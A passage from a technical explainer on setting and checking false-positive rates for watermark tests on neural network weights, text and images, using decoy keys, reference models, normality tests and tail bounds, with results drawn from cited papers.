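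To find the false-positive rate over models, we hold u fixed and let the unwatermarked models vary. We scale each test vector to length one and let m be the mean of these vectors and C their covariance matrix. The cosine then has mean u·m and variance uᵀCu. These equal 0 and 1/d for every key only if m is zero and the vectors vary equally in all directions. The full Beta law holds for every key only if the vectors are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, which may well not be true of trained networks.

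Suppose the million weights in unwatermarked models have a standard deviation of 0.02 but an average of 0.0002 instead of zero. The average is only 1% of the standard deviation, yet a key with equal positive entries would have a cosine of about 0.01 with every one of these models, giving a z-score of about 10. A properly drawn key is almost at right angles to that direction, so the nonzero average would typically change its z-score by only about 0.01. But a faulty key could produce false positives. If the owner's software drew the entries uniformly between 0 and 1, they would all be positive, and unwatermarked models would have z-scores of about 8.7.

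Gesny and colleagues measured this effect for three image watermark detectors, Stable Signature, TrustMark and VideoSeal. Each detector uses a neural network to turn an image into a list of numbers, which the test compares with a secret vector. The researchers ran a million unwatermarked images through each network. For every network, the average output was far from zero, the numbers were strongly correlated with each other, or both.

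They then counted false positives. Across ten million scores from ten random keys, the counts matched the formula, and the bias in the network's outputs had no visible effect. Next they chose the worst key they could, giving each entry the same sign as the corresponding entry of the network's average output. At the threshold where the formula gives a false-positive rate of one in a million, about one unwatermarked image in 100 passed the test.

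Their remedy, called whitening, is to subtract the average output and multiply the result by a matrix, calculated from the covariances, that removes the correlations and makes the spread equal in all directions. After whitening, the counts matched the formula for random keys and for the worst-case key, on two collections of a million images each. They could check this only down to a rate of about one in a million, since measuring rarer errors would need more images.

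This remedy is impractical for weights, because the covariance matrix for a million weights would have a trillion entries, far more than anyone could estimate from the available models. An owner can still estimate the mean and spread of the score for one key from a modest number of reference models.

A wrong null distribution can also go unnoticed if the owner checks it at only one threshold. Nurlanov and colleagues tested an older image watermark that compares lists of 74 numbers. For unwatermarked images, the Beta law predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.116, but the actual values were 0.211 and 0.062. At a threshold of z = 2, more than a third of unwatermarked images would be wrongly identified as watermarked, compared with the 2% that the law predicts. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the higher mean and narrower spread roughly cancel, so the threshold they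 fitted to the real scores, 0.488, is only slightly below the Beta law's threshold of about 0.52.

When a test's false-positive rate over models is unreliable, using the rate over keys instead can make the test valid. Tree-Ring, another image watermark, hides its pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. Its p-values are based on the assumption that the noise reconstructed from an unwatermarked image is normally distributed. Gesny and colleagues found that it isn't, and that the p-values for real images were much too low. They then held the image fixed and calculated how the score varies over random keys. The distribution of the keys is known, so this gives a valid p-value however the reconstructed noise is distributed.

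### How the two rates are connected

If a fraction α of keys would flag each unwatermarked model, then a randomly drawn key flags, on average, a fraction α of unwatermarked models. Some keys do worse, but at most one key in 100 can flag a fraction of 100α or more, since otherwise those keys alone would push the average above α. With z = 4, a properly drawn key therefore has at most a 1% chance of flagging more than 0.32% of unwatermarked models. By the same argument, at most one random key in 10,000 could be as bad as the worst-case key for the image detectors.

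When an owner reuses one key, the scores of related models are not independent. Suppose the key happens to give another company's unwatermarked model a z-score of 4, and a thousand developers publish fine-tuned versions of that model. Their raw weights are all nearly the same, so all thousand versions will score close to 4. The owner should count these scores as a single coincidence, because they all come from the same chance overlap between the key and the original model.

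## How to estimate the null distribution from unwatermarked models

An owner who drew the key at random can calculate the null distribution and state a false-positive rate over keys without scoring any reference models. The owner needs reference models if the key was not purely random, or to find out how often one particular key would flag other people's models.

An owner may choose a key along which the model's errors barely change, because it does less damage than a random one. The owner can look for such directions in the model's gradients. But gradients depend on the architecture and the training data, and other developers' models may share both with the owner's. An unwatermarked model may then have a higher cosine similarity with the key than chance predicts, even if it wasn't copied. The worst-case key that Gesny and colleagues built for image detectors is an extreme example. The formula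 can't give the size of this effect, so the owner has to measure it.

Even a properly random key can produce many false positives. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) describes a watermark that passes from a model to "students" trained to imitate it, and that the owner reads from the student's outputs or internal features. The test has the right false-positive rate on average over keys. But under a fixed key, the 30 unmarked models all gave nearly the same scores, so 98 of 100 keys never flagged any of them, while one key flagged 18. An owner who had drawn that key could have discovered the problem only by testing it on unmarked models.

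### A z-score measured against unrelated models

Papers on weight watermarks rarely standardise the cosine in this way. The closest example appears to be a fingerprint, which has no key. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of two language models by comparing the weight matrices that control attention, after undoing any reordering or sign changes. It compares every same-size pair among ten independently trained models with about 7 billion weights and ten with about 13 billion. The mean similarity was 0.49% over the 45 pairs of smaller models and 0.26% over the 45 pairs of larger ones.

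The z-scores they report for related models imply that they pooled all 90 unrelated pairs, with a mean similarity of about 0.38% and a standard deviation of about 0.28 percentage points. Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, is 99.95% similar to its parent and has a z-score of 355. The lowest z-score among their 60 related pairs is 12, for a Llama 3 model cut from 8 billion weights to 1 billion. Standardising matters because unrelated models can also have high raw similarities. With REEF, an earlier fingerprint, unrelated pairs in the same experiment had average similarities of 42% and 47%, and some exceeded 95%, so even true descendants had z-scores below 2.

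The most similar unrelated pair in *AWM* scored 1.5%, which is a z-score of about 4. A normal curve would produce such a pair about once in 30,000, but *AWM* had one in 90. Pooling the two model sizes probably contributed, since the smaller models' mean score is almost twice as high. The 90 pairs also come from only 20 models, so one unusual model can raise nine scores. These flaws are harmless when copies have z-scores in the hundreds, but they would matter for a watermark with an expected z-score of 6.

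### Which reference models to choose

A good reference model resembles what the suspect would be if its developer were innocent. It should have the same architecture as the suspect, so that the entries of the test vector line up with the key. Its developer should have trained it from a different random seed and on different data, without access to the marked model or its outputs. The owner then prepares it exactly like the suspect, using the same layers, subtracting the base in the same way and reordering neurons by the same method. If the suspect's weights are rounded to 4 bits, the owner should round the reference model's weights to 4 bits too.

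Small differences in training can change the scores of unwatermarked models. *DeepTracer* (2025) describes a watermark for image classifiers that the owner detects from a model's answers to special images, not from its weights. Unwatermarked classifiers trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, gave the watermark's answer 0.31% of the time. Those trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, gave it 4.50% of the time, probably because the watermark also depends on a combination of features from several classes. Both figures are far below the scheme's 20% threshold, but an estimate based only on MixUp models would have been too low for CutMix models.

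The right reference models also depend on how the suspect model's developer claims to have made it without copying. If the developer claims to have trained it from scratch, the owner needs other models trained from scratch. If the developer claims to have fine-tuned the same public model as the owner did, the owner needs other people's fine-tunes of that model and has to subtract the public model's weights from each.

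### Why fifty fine-tunes may count as one model

Public fine-tunes of one model are easy to collect, but fifty of them are not fifty independent references, because they share a base. Suppose the owner in the worked example uses them with raw weights. The shared base has a length of 20, and each fine-tune moves it by a length of 1. All fifty cosines contain the same chance overlap between the key and the base, typically about 0.001. They differ only in the overlap between the key and each fine-tune's weight changes, typically about 0.00005.

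The owner would therefore measure a standard deviation of 0.00005 instead of 0.001, and z-scores would be about 20 times too large. An unwatermarked model trained from scratch would typically have a z-score about 28 above or below zero, and about 44% of such models would exceed z = 4.

In general, let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two fine-tunes of the same base, compared with the full range of possible models. Then n fine-tunes tell the owner as much about the null mean as

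n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models would. Their standard deviation is also too small, by a factor of √(1 − ρ). In the example ρ is 0.9975, and fifty fine-tunes are worth one model. With ρ = 0.5 they would be worth two, and even with ρ = 0.1 they would be worth only about eight or nine. A safer approach is to keep one fine-tune from each base and let n be the number of bases.

Subtracting the base removes the base's overlap with the key, but similar training can create a new overlap. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, found that fine-tuning on a larger model's unmarked answers moves a model's weights along a broad direction associated with the task. If all the references learned the same task from similar data, they may overlap with the key in a way that a suspect trained on something else does not. Fine-tunes by different developers for different purposes make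 better references.

### Decoy keys

Training another large model is expensive, while a decoy key costs only a list of random numbers and one dot product. The owner generates M decoys, scores the suspect against each of them and against the real key, and counts how many decoys score at least as high as the real key. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys scoring at least as high)/(M + 1).

If the suspect is unrelated to the key, nothing distinguishes the real key from the decoys, so the real key is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the ranking. This holds whatever the score's distribution. The 1 in the numerator counts the real key and prevents a p-value of zero. With 999 decoys, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Matching the p-value of z = 4 on a normal curve takes about 31,600 decoys, which is still practical for a million weights.

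*Watermark Basins* uses this ranking for a text watermark. The owner suspects that someone trained a model on watermarked answers, but can see only that model's output. A small "probe" model converts the suspect's text into a gradient, much as in GaussMark. The owner does the same with text that the original model generates under the real key and under each of 999 decoys, then ranks the keys by the cosine between their gradients and the suspect's. The original model had to generate hundreds of answers for each decoy, so all 1,000 keys took about 450 GPU-hours. With a weight watermark, the key is already a direction, so the owner doesn't need to generate text or compute gradients for each decoy.

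The owner must generate the decoys in the same way as the real key. Suppose the faulty software in the earlier example made every entry of the real key positive, while the decoys have entries of both signs. On the unmarked models in that example, the real key would score about 9 and the decoys around zero, so the real key would rank first every time. Decoys generated with the same faulty software would score just as high, and the real key would have no advantage.

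The same applies to a key shaped by gradients. If the owner drew a random vector and then removed the directions that harm the model most, each decoy needs its own random vector and the same removal, using gradients from the same unmarked model and data. If the owner's procedure has no random step, for example because it always picks the least harmful direction, repeating it gives the same key, so the owner can't generate decoys and has to rely on reference models.

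Testing with wrong keys can quickly expose a bad threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested several language-model weight watermarks this way, accepting a claim when the score for the recovered message reached 0.75. With ELLMark, an earlier scheme, 176 of 200 invalid keys passed. With their own scheme, LineageMark, one of 200 passed, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2.4%.

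When an exact formula exists, testing wrong keys is a way to check the software. For the trigger watermark in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 0.029% for matching 14 of 50 triggers. In 36,000 trials for each dataset, the observed rate was 0.014% on images of handwritten digits and 0.042% on images of clothing. The formula predicts about 10 false positives per dataset, and chance could easily account for the observed counts of about 5 and 15. Huang and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution, a standard counting formula, to calculate the p-value over every possible set of word pairs, so they don't need to sample decoys.

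Decoys give the false-positive rate over keys, but they can't show whether the real key produces too many false positives on other models. *Watermark Basins* checked this by testing 1,000 keys on 43 public models, each sampled at three settings, which gave 129 unmarked cases. At a nominal rate of 5%, the median key flagged 4.3% of the cases, one key in ten flagged 9.9% or more, and the worst key flagged between 23% and 26%, depending on the version of the watermark.

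Some of this spread is luck. With 129 independent cases, the worst of 1,000 good keys could flag about 13.5% of them by chance. The cases are also less varied than their number suggests, since 17 of the 43 models belong to the Qwen family. But shared structure clearly matters too. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues got these results after removing the 100 main directions in which unmarked models vary. Without that step, the typical key flagged nothing, but one key in twenty flagged at least 38% of the cases. An owner who plans to use one key for years should therefore test it on reference models before marking anything, and replace it if it scores unusually high.

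### How MeMark sets and tests a threshold

*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) watermarks spiking neural networks, whose neurons build up charge and fire when it reaches a threshold. The key consists of a secret input, 64 positions in the network and 64 bits. When the model receives the secret input, each chosen neuron's charge should be above its firing threshold if its bit is 1 and below it if its bit is 0. The score is the number of matching bits rather than a cosine, but the same calibration procedure would work just as well for a cosine.

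Researchers tried 6,000 random keys on five watermarked copies of SpikeGPT, a language model with 215 million weights, and on one unwatermarked copy. The highest score from a wrong key was 50, so they set the threshold at 51. They then tested 30,000 new random keys on 20 watermarked copies and the unwatermarked one. None of the new keys reached 51, and all 20 genuine keys scored from 55 to 62.

Testing the threshold requires new keys, because a threshold set just above the highest score in a group always gives zero false positives on that group. On the same models, a new random key has at most a 1 in 6,001 chance of scoring higher than all of 6,000 earlier keys.

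Riaño and colleagues count a wrong key as one false positive if any of the 21 copies accepts it. They found no errors among 30,000 keys, which puts the per-key false-positive rate below 0.010% with 95% confidence. Treating all 630,000 combinations of key and copy as separate trials would have given a limit 21 times lower, but the copies all descend from one model, so several may well accept the same wrong key.

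For this score, the owner can also calculate the false-positive rate. Each bit of a random key is a fair coin toss, so the number of matches with any given model has the same distribution as the number of heads in 64 tosses. The chance of 51 or more matches is about one in a million. The chance of reaching 51 on at least one of 21 copies is at most 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the limit that 30,000 trials could establish.

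The experiment is more useful for the team's second score, which accounts for how far each charge is from the firing threshold. The coin-toss formula doesn't apply to this score because its null distribution depends on those distances. With a cut-off chosen during calibration, 2 of 30,005 wrong keys passed.

### The cost of having few references

Counting false positives on a handful of unwatermarked models establishes very little about the false-positive rate. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* reports no false positives in a test of ten independent models, each with a fresh key. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the rate is below 25.89%. To establish a rate as low as that of z = 4 by counting, an owner would need about 95,000 independent models with no false positives, which is more models than anyone can train.

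The alternative is to assume that the null distribution is normal, which needs checking, and to estimate its mean and standard deviation as x̄ and s from n reference scores. A suspect model with score x then has a z-score of (x − x̄)/s. Using the standard normal distribution to convert this z-score to a false-positive rate gives too low a rate, because x̄ and s both contain estimation error.

The correction has two parts. An innocent suspect's score varies around the true mean with variance σ², and the estimated mean x̄ varies around it with variance σ²/n. The difference x − x̄ therefore has variance σ²(1 + 1/n), so the owner should compute

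t = (x − x̄)/(s√(1 + 1/n)).

The estimate s is also uncertain, typically by about 24% with ten references and 13% with thirty. If s is too small, an ordinary score looks extreme. Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom allows for this because it has heavier tails than the normal curve, especially when n is small. The owner gets the p-value by comparing t with that distribution.

The table shows what happens if the owner ignores the correction and declares a watermark whenever (x − x̄)/s is at least 4. The last column gives the uncorrected score the owner would need to match the false-positive rate of z = 4 with a known null distribution.

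| Reference models | False-positive rate at an uncorrected score of 4 | Uncorrected score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 in 100 | 19 |
| 10 | 2.1 in 1,000 | 7.3 |
| 30 | 2.4 in 10,000 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 6.6 in 100,000 | 4.2 |
| null known exactly | 3.2 in 100,000 | 4.0 |

For example, suppose ten reference models have a mean cosine of 0.0002 and a standard deviation of 0.0011, and the suspect has a cosine of 0.006. The uncorrected score is 5.3, which gives a p-value of about 1 in 15 million under a normal distribution. The corrected score is t = 5.0, which gives a p-value of about 1 in 2,800 with nine degrees of freedom. This is still strong evidence, but the corrected p-value is thousands of times larger than the uncorrected one.

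These figures assume that the references are independent. If thirty references come from ten base models and those from the same base are very similar, the row for ten is more accurate. An owner with a random key should keep using the calculated null distribution for the false-positive rate over keys, and use the references to check it. Replacing its known standard deviation with an estimate from ten models would raise the required score from 4 to 7.3 for no benefit.

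### Normal curves fitted to other scores

Several watermarks for text, training data and model outputs use a fitted normal curve, but none of them measures cosine similarity with the weights. They also count different things as one observation, so their false-positive rates mean different things.

*SLIM* (Wu and Cao, 2026) marks training data by adding rewritten versions of a passage, each with a different continuation, so that a model trained on them becomes erratic where the continuations begin. To test a model, Wu and Cao generate 60 continuations from the passage's opening and 60 from a slightly shorter opening, then compare how similar the continuations in each group are. The score is a Welch t-statistic, a standard measure of the difference between two averages. It doesn't follow its textbook distribution here, because the 1,770 pairs in each group reuse the same 60 continuations.

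They therefore scored 60 unmarked passages, found the scores roughly normal, and set the threshold at two standard deviations on either side of the mean. All three marked passages fell outside it. With 60 observations, this threshold gives a false-positive rate of about 5%. Because the observations are passages and not models, they serve as decoys. They show how often an unmarked passage would look marked, but not how often an unwatermarked model would look watermarked.

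Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes within the Reasoning*, use a score closer to a cosine. They take the probabilities a suspect model assigns to possible next words, correct them for a general drift caused by later training, scale the result to length one and project it onto a secret signature. They fit the normal curve to responses from unwatermarked models. Responses from one model share that model's peculiarities, just as fine-tunes share those of their base model. A thousand responses from three models would therefore provide little evidence about a fourth, so a claim about models has to use the number of models as n.

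In *ChainMark* (Li-Chen and Kim, 2026), each observation is a text. A key sorts the vocabulary into groups arranged in a circle, and the marked model often has to choose its next word from the next group. The test counts how often a text moves to the next group and converts the count to a z-score, assuming that unmarked words fall into the groups at random. Real text is less random, and a threshold meant to give 1% false positives gave 2.1% on 3,000 unmarked texts. Recomputing the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the actual scores of unmarked texts reduced this to 1.2%. Extreme scores were still more common than under a normal distribution, so for false-positive rates of 0.5% or lower, Li-Chen and Kim recommend taking the threshold directly from the ranked scores of unmarked texts.

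## How to check that the unwatermarked scores are normal

A threshold of z = 4 gives 3.2 false positives in 100,000 only if the scores of unwatermarked models are normally distributed. When the key is properly random and the suspect model is fixed, the owner can rely on the Beta law, which is almost exactly normal for a million weights. No such law covers the scores that many different models get with one key. Student's t correction for a small number of reference models doesn't solve this, because it also assumes normal scores.

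The owner can check two sets of scores, after converting them to z-scores with the null mean and standard deviation that the real test will use. The first set comes from scoring one model against many decoy keys. If the keys are normally distributed, these scores must follow the Beta law, so a poor fit suggests a bug, such as a faulty random number generator. The second set comes from scoring many reference models against the real key. A poor fit in this set means the formula gives the wrong false-positive rate over models.

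### Plots, summary figures and formal tests

A histogram shows how many scores fall into each bin. It can reveal large problems, such as two humps because the reference models come from two families, or one model far from all the others. With 20 scores in seven bins, each bin holds only about three on average, so chance can produce almost any shape.

A quantile-quantile plot shows every score separately. The owner sorts the scores and plots each one against the value expected at that rank in a normal sample of the same size. Among 20 normal scores, the highest should be about 1.9 and the second highest about 1.4. Normal scores lie close to a straight line. The line's slope is their standard deviation, and its height in the middle is their mean. If the points at the right-hand end curve upwards, high scores are more common than in a normal distribution, and the test will produce too many false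 positives.

Skewness and kurtosis each describe the shape of the score distribution with one number. Skewness is the average cube of the standardised scores, which is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and positive if the high scores stretch out further than the low ones. Kurtosis is the average fourth power, which is 3 for a normal curve and larger if extreme scores are common. In normal samples, chance typically moves skewness by √(6/n) and kurtosis by √(24/n), which is about 0.5 and 1.1 for 20 scores, and about 0.04 and 0.08 for 4,000. A single score of 6 among 4,000 raises the kurtosis by about 0.3, four times its usual variation. Kurtosis is therefore good at revealing outliers, but only if the sample contains them.

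Three formal tests are in common use, and each gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the scores are normal.

- The Shapiro–Wilk test measures roughly how straight the quantile-quantile plot is. It ignores the line's slope and height, so it can't detect a wrong mean or standard deviation.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of scores below each value with the share that the normal curve predicts, and takes the largest gap. It can detect a wrong mean or standard deviation, but it is weak in the tails, where both shares are close to 0 or 1.
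- The Anderson–Darling test adds up the squared gaps over the whole range and gives more weight to those in the tails.

An owner who already has a null mean and standard deviation should use one of the last two tests to compare the z-scores with a normal curve of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An owner who estimates the mean and standard deviation from the scores under test needs different tables of critical values, because a curve fitted to the scores tends to lie closer to them than one fixed in advance. Hubert Lilliefors published such a table for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in 1967.

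### Why 20 scores are too few and 4,000 can be too many

At the usual 5% level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the normal curve if the largest gap between the scores' cumulative distribution and the normal one exceeds 0.294 for 20 scores or 0.0215 for 4,000. Suppose the unwatermarked scores are normal, but their mean is higher than the owner thinks. With 20 scores, the true gap reaches the cut-off only when the mean is wrong by about 0.75 standard deviations, which makes the false-positive rate at z = 4 about 18 times too high. With 4,000 scores, an error of 0.054 standard deviations is enough, and that raises the rate by only a quarter. A pass with 20 scores is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is safe. With 4,000, the scores may fail the test because of an error too small to matter.

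A non-normal shape is also easy to miss. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, looks much like a normal curve in the middle, but its draws exceed z = 4 about once in 560, which is 56 times as often as draws from a normal distribution. A sample of twenty scores from it would still usually pass the Shapiro–Wilk test.

A sample of 4,000 normal scores rarely includes one as high as 4, because such scores occur only about once in 31,600. The highest is typically about 3.6. Any test of normality compares the curve only with the scores in the sample, so the owner is extrapolating beyond the highest score. Suppose one unwatermarked model in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group whose z-scores have a standard deviation of 5. The overall false-positive rate at z = 4 would be nearly eight times what the normal curve predicts. Yet 98% of samples of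 20 models would contain none of the unusual ones, and the largest gap between the true curve and the normal one would be about 0.0003, far too small for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 4,000 scores to detect.

### How small errors grow in the tail

The normal curve falls so steeply at z = 4 that a small error in the mean or spread changes the false-positive rate a great deal. The table shows how many times too high the rate becomes if the scores are normal but the owner has the mean, the spread or both wrong.

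| Error in the null distribution | At z = 2 | At z = 4 | At z = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean half a standard deviation higher | 2.9 | 7.3 | 19 |
| True standard deviation 25% larger | 2.4 | 22 | 800 |
| Both | 5.1 | 81 | 5,500 |

If the true standard deviation is 25% larger than the owner's figure, a model that appears to be 4 standard deviations above the mean is actually 3.2 above it. A normally distributed score is at least that high about seven times in 10,000. Raising the threshold lowers the actual false-positive rate but makes the stated rate less reliable.

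The error in the spread distorts the false-positive rate at z = 4 more than the error in the mean does, and it is harder to detect. Shifting the mean by half a standard deviation produces a gap of 0.20 between the true and assumed curves, while a 25% error in the spread produces a gap of only 0.054. It takes about 50 scores for the first gap to reach the Kolmogorov–Smirnov cut-off and about 640 for the second. The owner should therefore start by comparing the standard deviation of the reference scores with its expected value, which checks the spread more directly than any test of overall shape.

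### How many scores would confirm the rate

The most direct check is to count how many unwatermarked scores reach the threshold. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance that n independent scores all stay below the threshold is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If none of the n scores reaches the threshold, the owner can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, or 0.6% for 500 scores.

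The owner needs about 95,000 trials without a false positive to bring the 95% upper limit down to 3.2 in 100,000, the rate a normal curve gives at z = 4. If the normal curve is exactly right, though, that many trials will probably produce some false positives, with about three expected. With three, the limit is about 8 in 100,000. This many trials can rule out a rate several times too high, but confirming the exact rate takes far more trials.

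The trials must also be independent. Scoring one model against 95,000 decoy keys meets this condition, and an ordinary computer can do this for a million weights in under an hour. The result applies only to the false-positive rate over keys, since nobody has enough unrelated models to test the rate over models the same way.

### Checks on text watermarks

Some of the most careful checks of this kind were done on text watermarks. Each observation in them is a text, so the rates they found don't carry over to weights, but the ways the normal curve failed are instructive.

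Early work on text watermarks checked the false-positive rate on only about 500 unmarked texts, too few to establish any rate below 0.6%. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) scored 100,000 Wikipedia texts with each of ten keys, giving a million scores per setting. False positives were much more common than the normal curve predicted, especially when the predicted rate was low.

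Fernandez and colleagues found two causes. The first was the normal approximation, which is poor for short or repetitive texts. They replaced it with exact formulas based on the binomial distribution for counts of green tokens and a gamma distribution for another kind of text watermark. The second cause was repetition. The key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens are green, so a phrase that occurs 20 times gives the same result 20 times, and the test counts one coincidence as 20 pieces of evidence. One ordinary text about a genus of insects, full of repeated tokens, got a p-value of 10⁻²¹. To correct this, they counted each combination of token and context only once. With both changes, the observed rates matched the theory, except for a slight excess when the whole text used a single green list.

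A repeating key can also make the z-scores spread too widely, although repeated weights do no harm if the key is random. Suppose the owner's software restarts its random number generator for each of ten layers of equal size, so that all ten get the same pattern. If the test vector is also nearly the same in every layer, the z-scores of unwatermarked models will have a standard deviation of √10, about 3.2, instead of 1. About one unwatermarked model in ten would then exceed z = 4.

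In *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, Ceppi and Sanchez (2026) describe a text watermark that decides whether each token is green by a separate random draw, instead of shuffling the whole vocabulary as the original method does. They applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to scores from 4,000 unmarked texts for each method and setting, a larger sample than most such tests use. The test rejected the standard normal curve every time.

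Some of the rejections of normality matter little in practice. When the green list depended only on the preceding token, the p-values were all below one in a billion, but the means were between 0.05 and 0.14 and the standard deviations between 0.97 and 1.04. Normal curves with those means and standard deviations would put the false-positive rate at z = 4 between 0.8 and 2.2 times its nominal value. Part of the departure from normality is unavoidable because the number of green tokens is always a whole number, so its distribution can't match a smooth curve exactly. The 4,000 texts also came from only 500 prompts, so they may provide less independent evidence than the p-values assume.

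The deviations were larger when a token's colour also depended on the token itself. The last column of the table shows the false-positive rate at z = 4 for a normal curve with the observed mean and standard deviation, divided by the nominal rate.

| How tokens become green | Share green | Mean | Standard deviation | Largest gap | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled vocabulary | 25% | −0.52 | 1.16 | 0.239 | 1.4 |
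| Separate draws | 25% | −0.27 | 1.16 | 0.137 | 3.6 |
| Shuffled vocabulary | 50% | −0.21 | 1.26 | 0.139 | 14 |
| Separate draws | 50% | −0.10 | 1.14 | 0.087 | 5.2 |

The distribution with the largest gap has the lowest implied false-positive rate because its gap comes mostly from a low mean, which moves scores away from the threshold. The dangerous error is the larger spread in the third row. An owner who ranked these four null distributions by their Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values would therefore worry most about the safest one. Ceppi and Sanchez trace the difference between the two methods to the function that turns tokens into random numbers, which is another reason to check the generator behind a key separately.

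### The same test on two vocabularies

A null distribution that holds for one model can fail for another. In *TANGO*, Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues (2026) describe a watermark for language models that fill in the words of a passage in no fixed order. The key divides the vocabulary into three "colours" with equal numbers of tokens. The detector counts how many pairs of tokens, two positions apart, have colours that satisfy a fixed rule. By chance, one pair in three should satisfy it. The researchers scored unmarked web text and strings of random tokens using the vocabularies of two models, LLaDA and Dream.

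| Vocabulary | Unmarked text | Number of texts | Mean z | Standard deviation | Above z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | random tokens | 500 | −0.07 | 0.99 | 0 |
| LLaDA | natural | 500 | −0.46 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Dream | random tokens | 300 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Dream | natural | 300 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 3 |

For LLaDA, none of the 500 natural texts scored above z = 4. Arabi and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.74% on the false-positive rate, slightly above the 0.6% from the 3/n rule because they use a two-sided interval. This bound is more than 200 times the rate the normal curve predicts, so the result does little to confirm that prediction. The low mean is better evidence that the threshold is safe for this vocabulary.

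For Dream, 3 of 300 natural texts (1%) scored above z = 4, whereas the standard normal curve predicts 0.003%. A normal curve with the observed mean and standard deviation predicts 0.4%, or about one text in 300. The shifted mean therefore explains much of the excess, and three texts are too few to show whether the tail is also too heavy.

Random tokens gave nearly perfect scores with both vocabularies, so the arithmetic was correct and the problem lay in natural text. Words that occur close together tend to have related colours, and the three colours aren't equally common. With the default key for LLaDA, they made up 32%, 29% and 39% of natural text. The effect was much worse when the key clustered words by meaning so that similar words got the same colour. With two colours, this version flagged 60% of unmarked texts. A weight key chosen from a model's gradients carries a similar risk. Arabi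 and colleagues recommend setting the threshold for each new model on its own unwatermarked text. For weights, the equivalent is to repeat the check for each architecture and each way of preparing the test vector.

### A check far into the tail for images

The image watermark of Nurlanov and colleagues uses a cosine score, so its null distribution is the closest to that of the weight test. They check whether the Beta law fits the scores of unwatermarked images before they use it. It fits the scores from their own watermark after they subtract the average output for unwatermarked images. They reject it for the older watermark, whose scores have a mean of 0.211 instead of 0, and fit another Beta distribution to the observed scores.

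They also tested the law at a much stricter threshold. They mixed several marked copies of an image and compared the result with every key in a registry of up to a million keys. For the largest registry, they allowed each key a false-positive rate of one in 100 million, so that about 1% of searches would accuse an innocent user. They ran these searches on 2,000 images with three registries, about six billion comparisons for each number of mixed copies. Across all registry sizes and numbers of copies, between 0.9% and 1.3% of searches accused an innocent user.

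This is strong evidence about the far tail, and it could be collected only because testing extra keys takes almost no compute. It applies to random keys tested on those 2,000 images. Nurlanov and colleagues warn that a good fit on unwatermarked samples doesn't certify the probability of rare events, and that a new kind of image needs a new check.

### What to do if the normal curve doesn't fit

If the doubt is about the rate over keys, the simplest remedy is to rank the real key's score among the scores of more decoy keys, which works for any distribution. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* uses such a rank test for its watermark, TwinMark, which the owner reads from a model's outputs or features instead of its weights. The exact formula for TwinMark's p-values assumes that the hidden message is independent of everything else derived from the key, but the software generates both from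 one 32-byte seed. The rank test avoids this assumption by repeating the entire procedure, including the steps that select part of the key, with 1,999 fresh keys, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 2,000. Every marked model reached this minimum when the owner could read the outputs that carried its mark, and the lowest p-value for any unmarked model was 0.009.

The rank test also works for a score that combines several others. TwinMark has up to four p-values per model, and the rank test uses the most extreme of them for every key, real or fresh, so the owner doesn't need to correct for picking the best of four. A weight-watermark owner who scores each layer separately and reports only the highest score can do the same by taking the highest layer score for each decoy.

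For the false-positive rate over models, the owner can use an empirical quantile, which means reading the threshold directly from the ranked reference scores. If the threshold is just above the highest of n independent reference scores, a new unwatermarked model from the same population has at most a 1 in n + 1 chance of reaching it. That limit is 3.2% with 30 reference models, and lowering it to 1% takes 99 models. These rates are averages over possible sets of reference models. In about one set in 20, the highest score is so low that the true rate exceeds 3/n, which is 10% for 30 models. Thirty models are too few to set a threshold this way for a rate like 3 in 100,000.

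An owner with few reference models can instead use a bound that holds for every distribution. Cantelli's inequality states that a score lies k or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). The proof takes three steps:

1. Let Z be the standardised score and a any positive number. If Z is at least k, then (Z + a)² is at least (k + a)².
2. The average of (Z + a)² is 1 + a², because Z has mean 0 and variance 1. The probability that Z reaches k is therefore at most (1 + a²)/(k + a)².
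3. The choice a = 1/k makes this limit as small as possible and gives 1/(1 + k²).

At z = 4, Cantelli's inequality bounds the false-positive rate at 1/17, or 5.9%, nearly 2,000 times the normal rate. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, since a score that equals 4 with probability 1/17 and −0.25 otherwise has mean 0 and variance 1. To guarantee the normal rate of 3.2 in 100,000 this way, the owner would need a z-score of about 178. Most tests on raw weights can't reach that, but subtracting the base model's weights can bring the score close. The fine-tuned copy in the worked example had a z-score of 119, which gives a bound of about 7 in 100,000.

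The inequality requires the true mean and standard deviation, so its bound isn't guaranteed if the owner has estimated them badly. Other bounds are tighter but assume more. For their count of matching pairs, Arabi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to derive a limit of 8.2 false positives in 10,000 at z = 4, without assuming that the scores are normal. The derivation does assume that the pairs match independently, each with a one-in-three chance. Natural text scored with Dream's vocabulary breaks those assumptions, and its observed rate of 1% is 12 times the limit.

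## How to choose a threshold for a given false-positive rate

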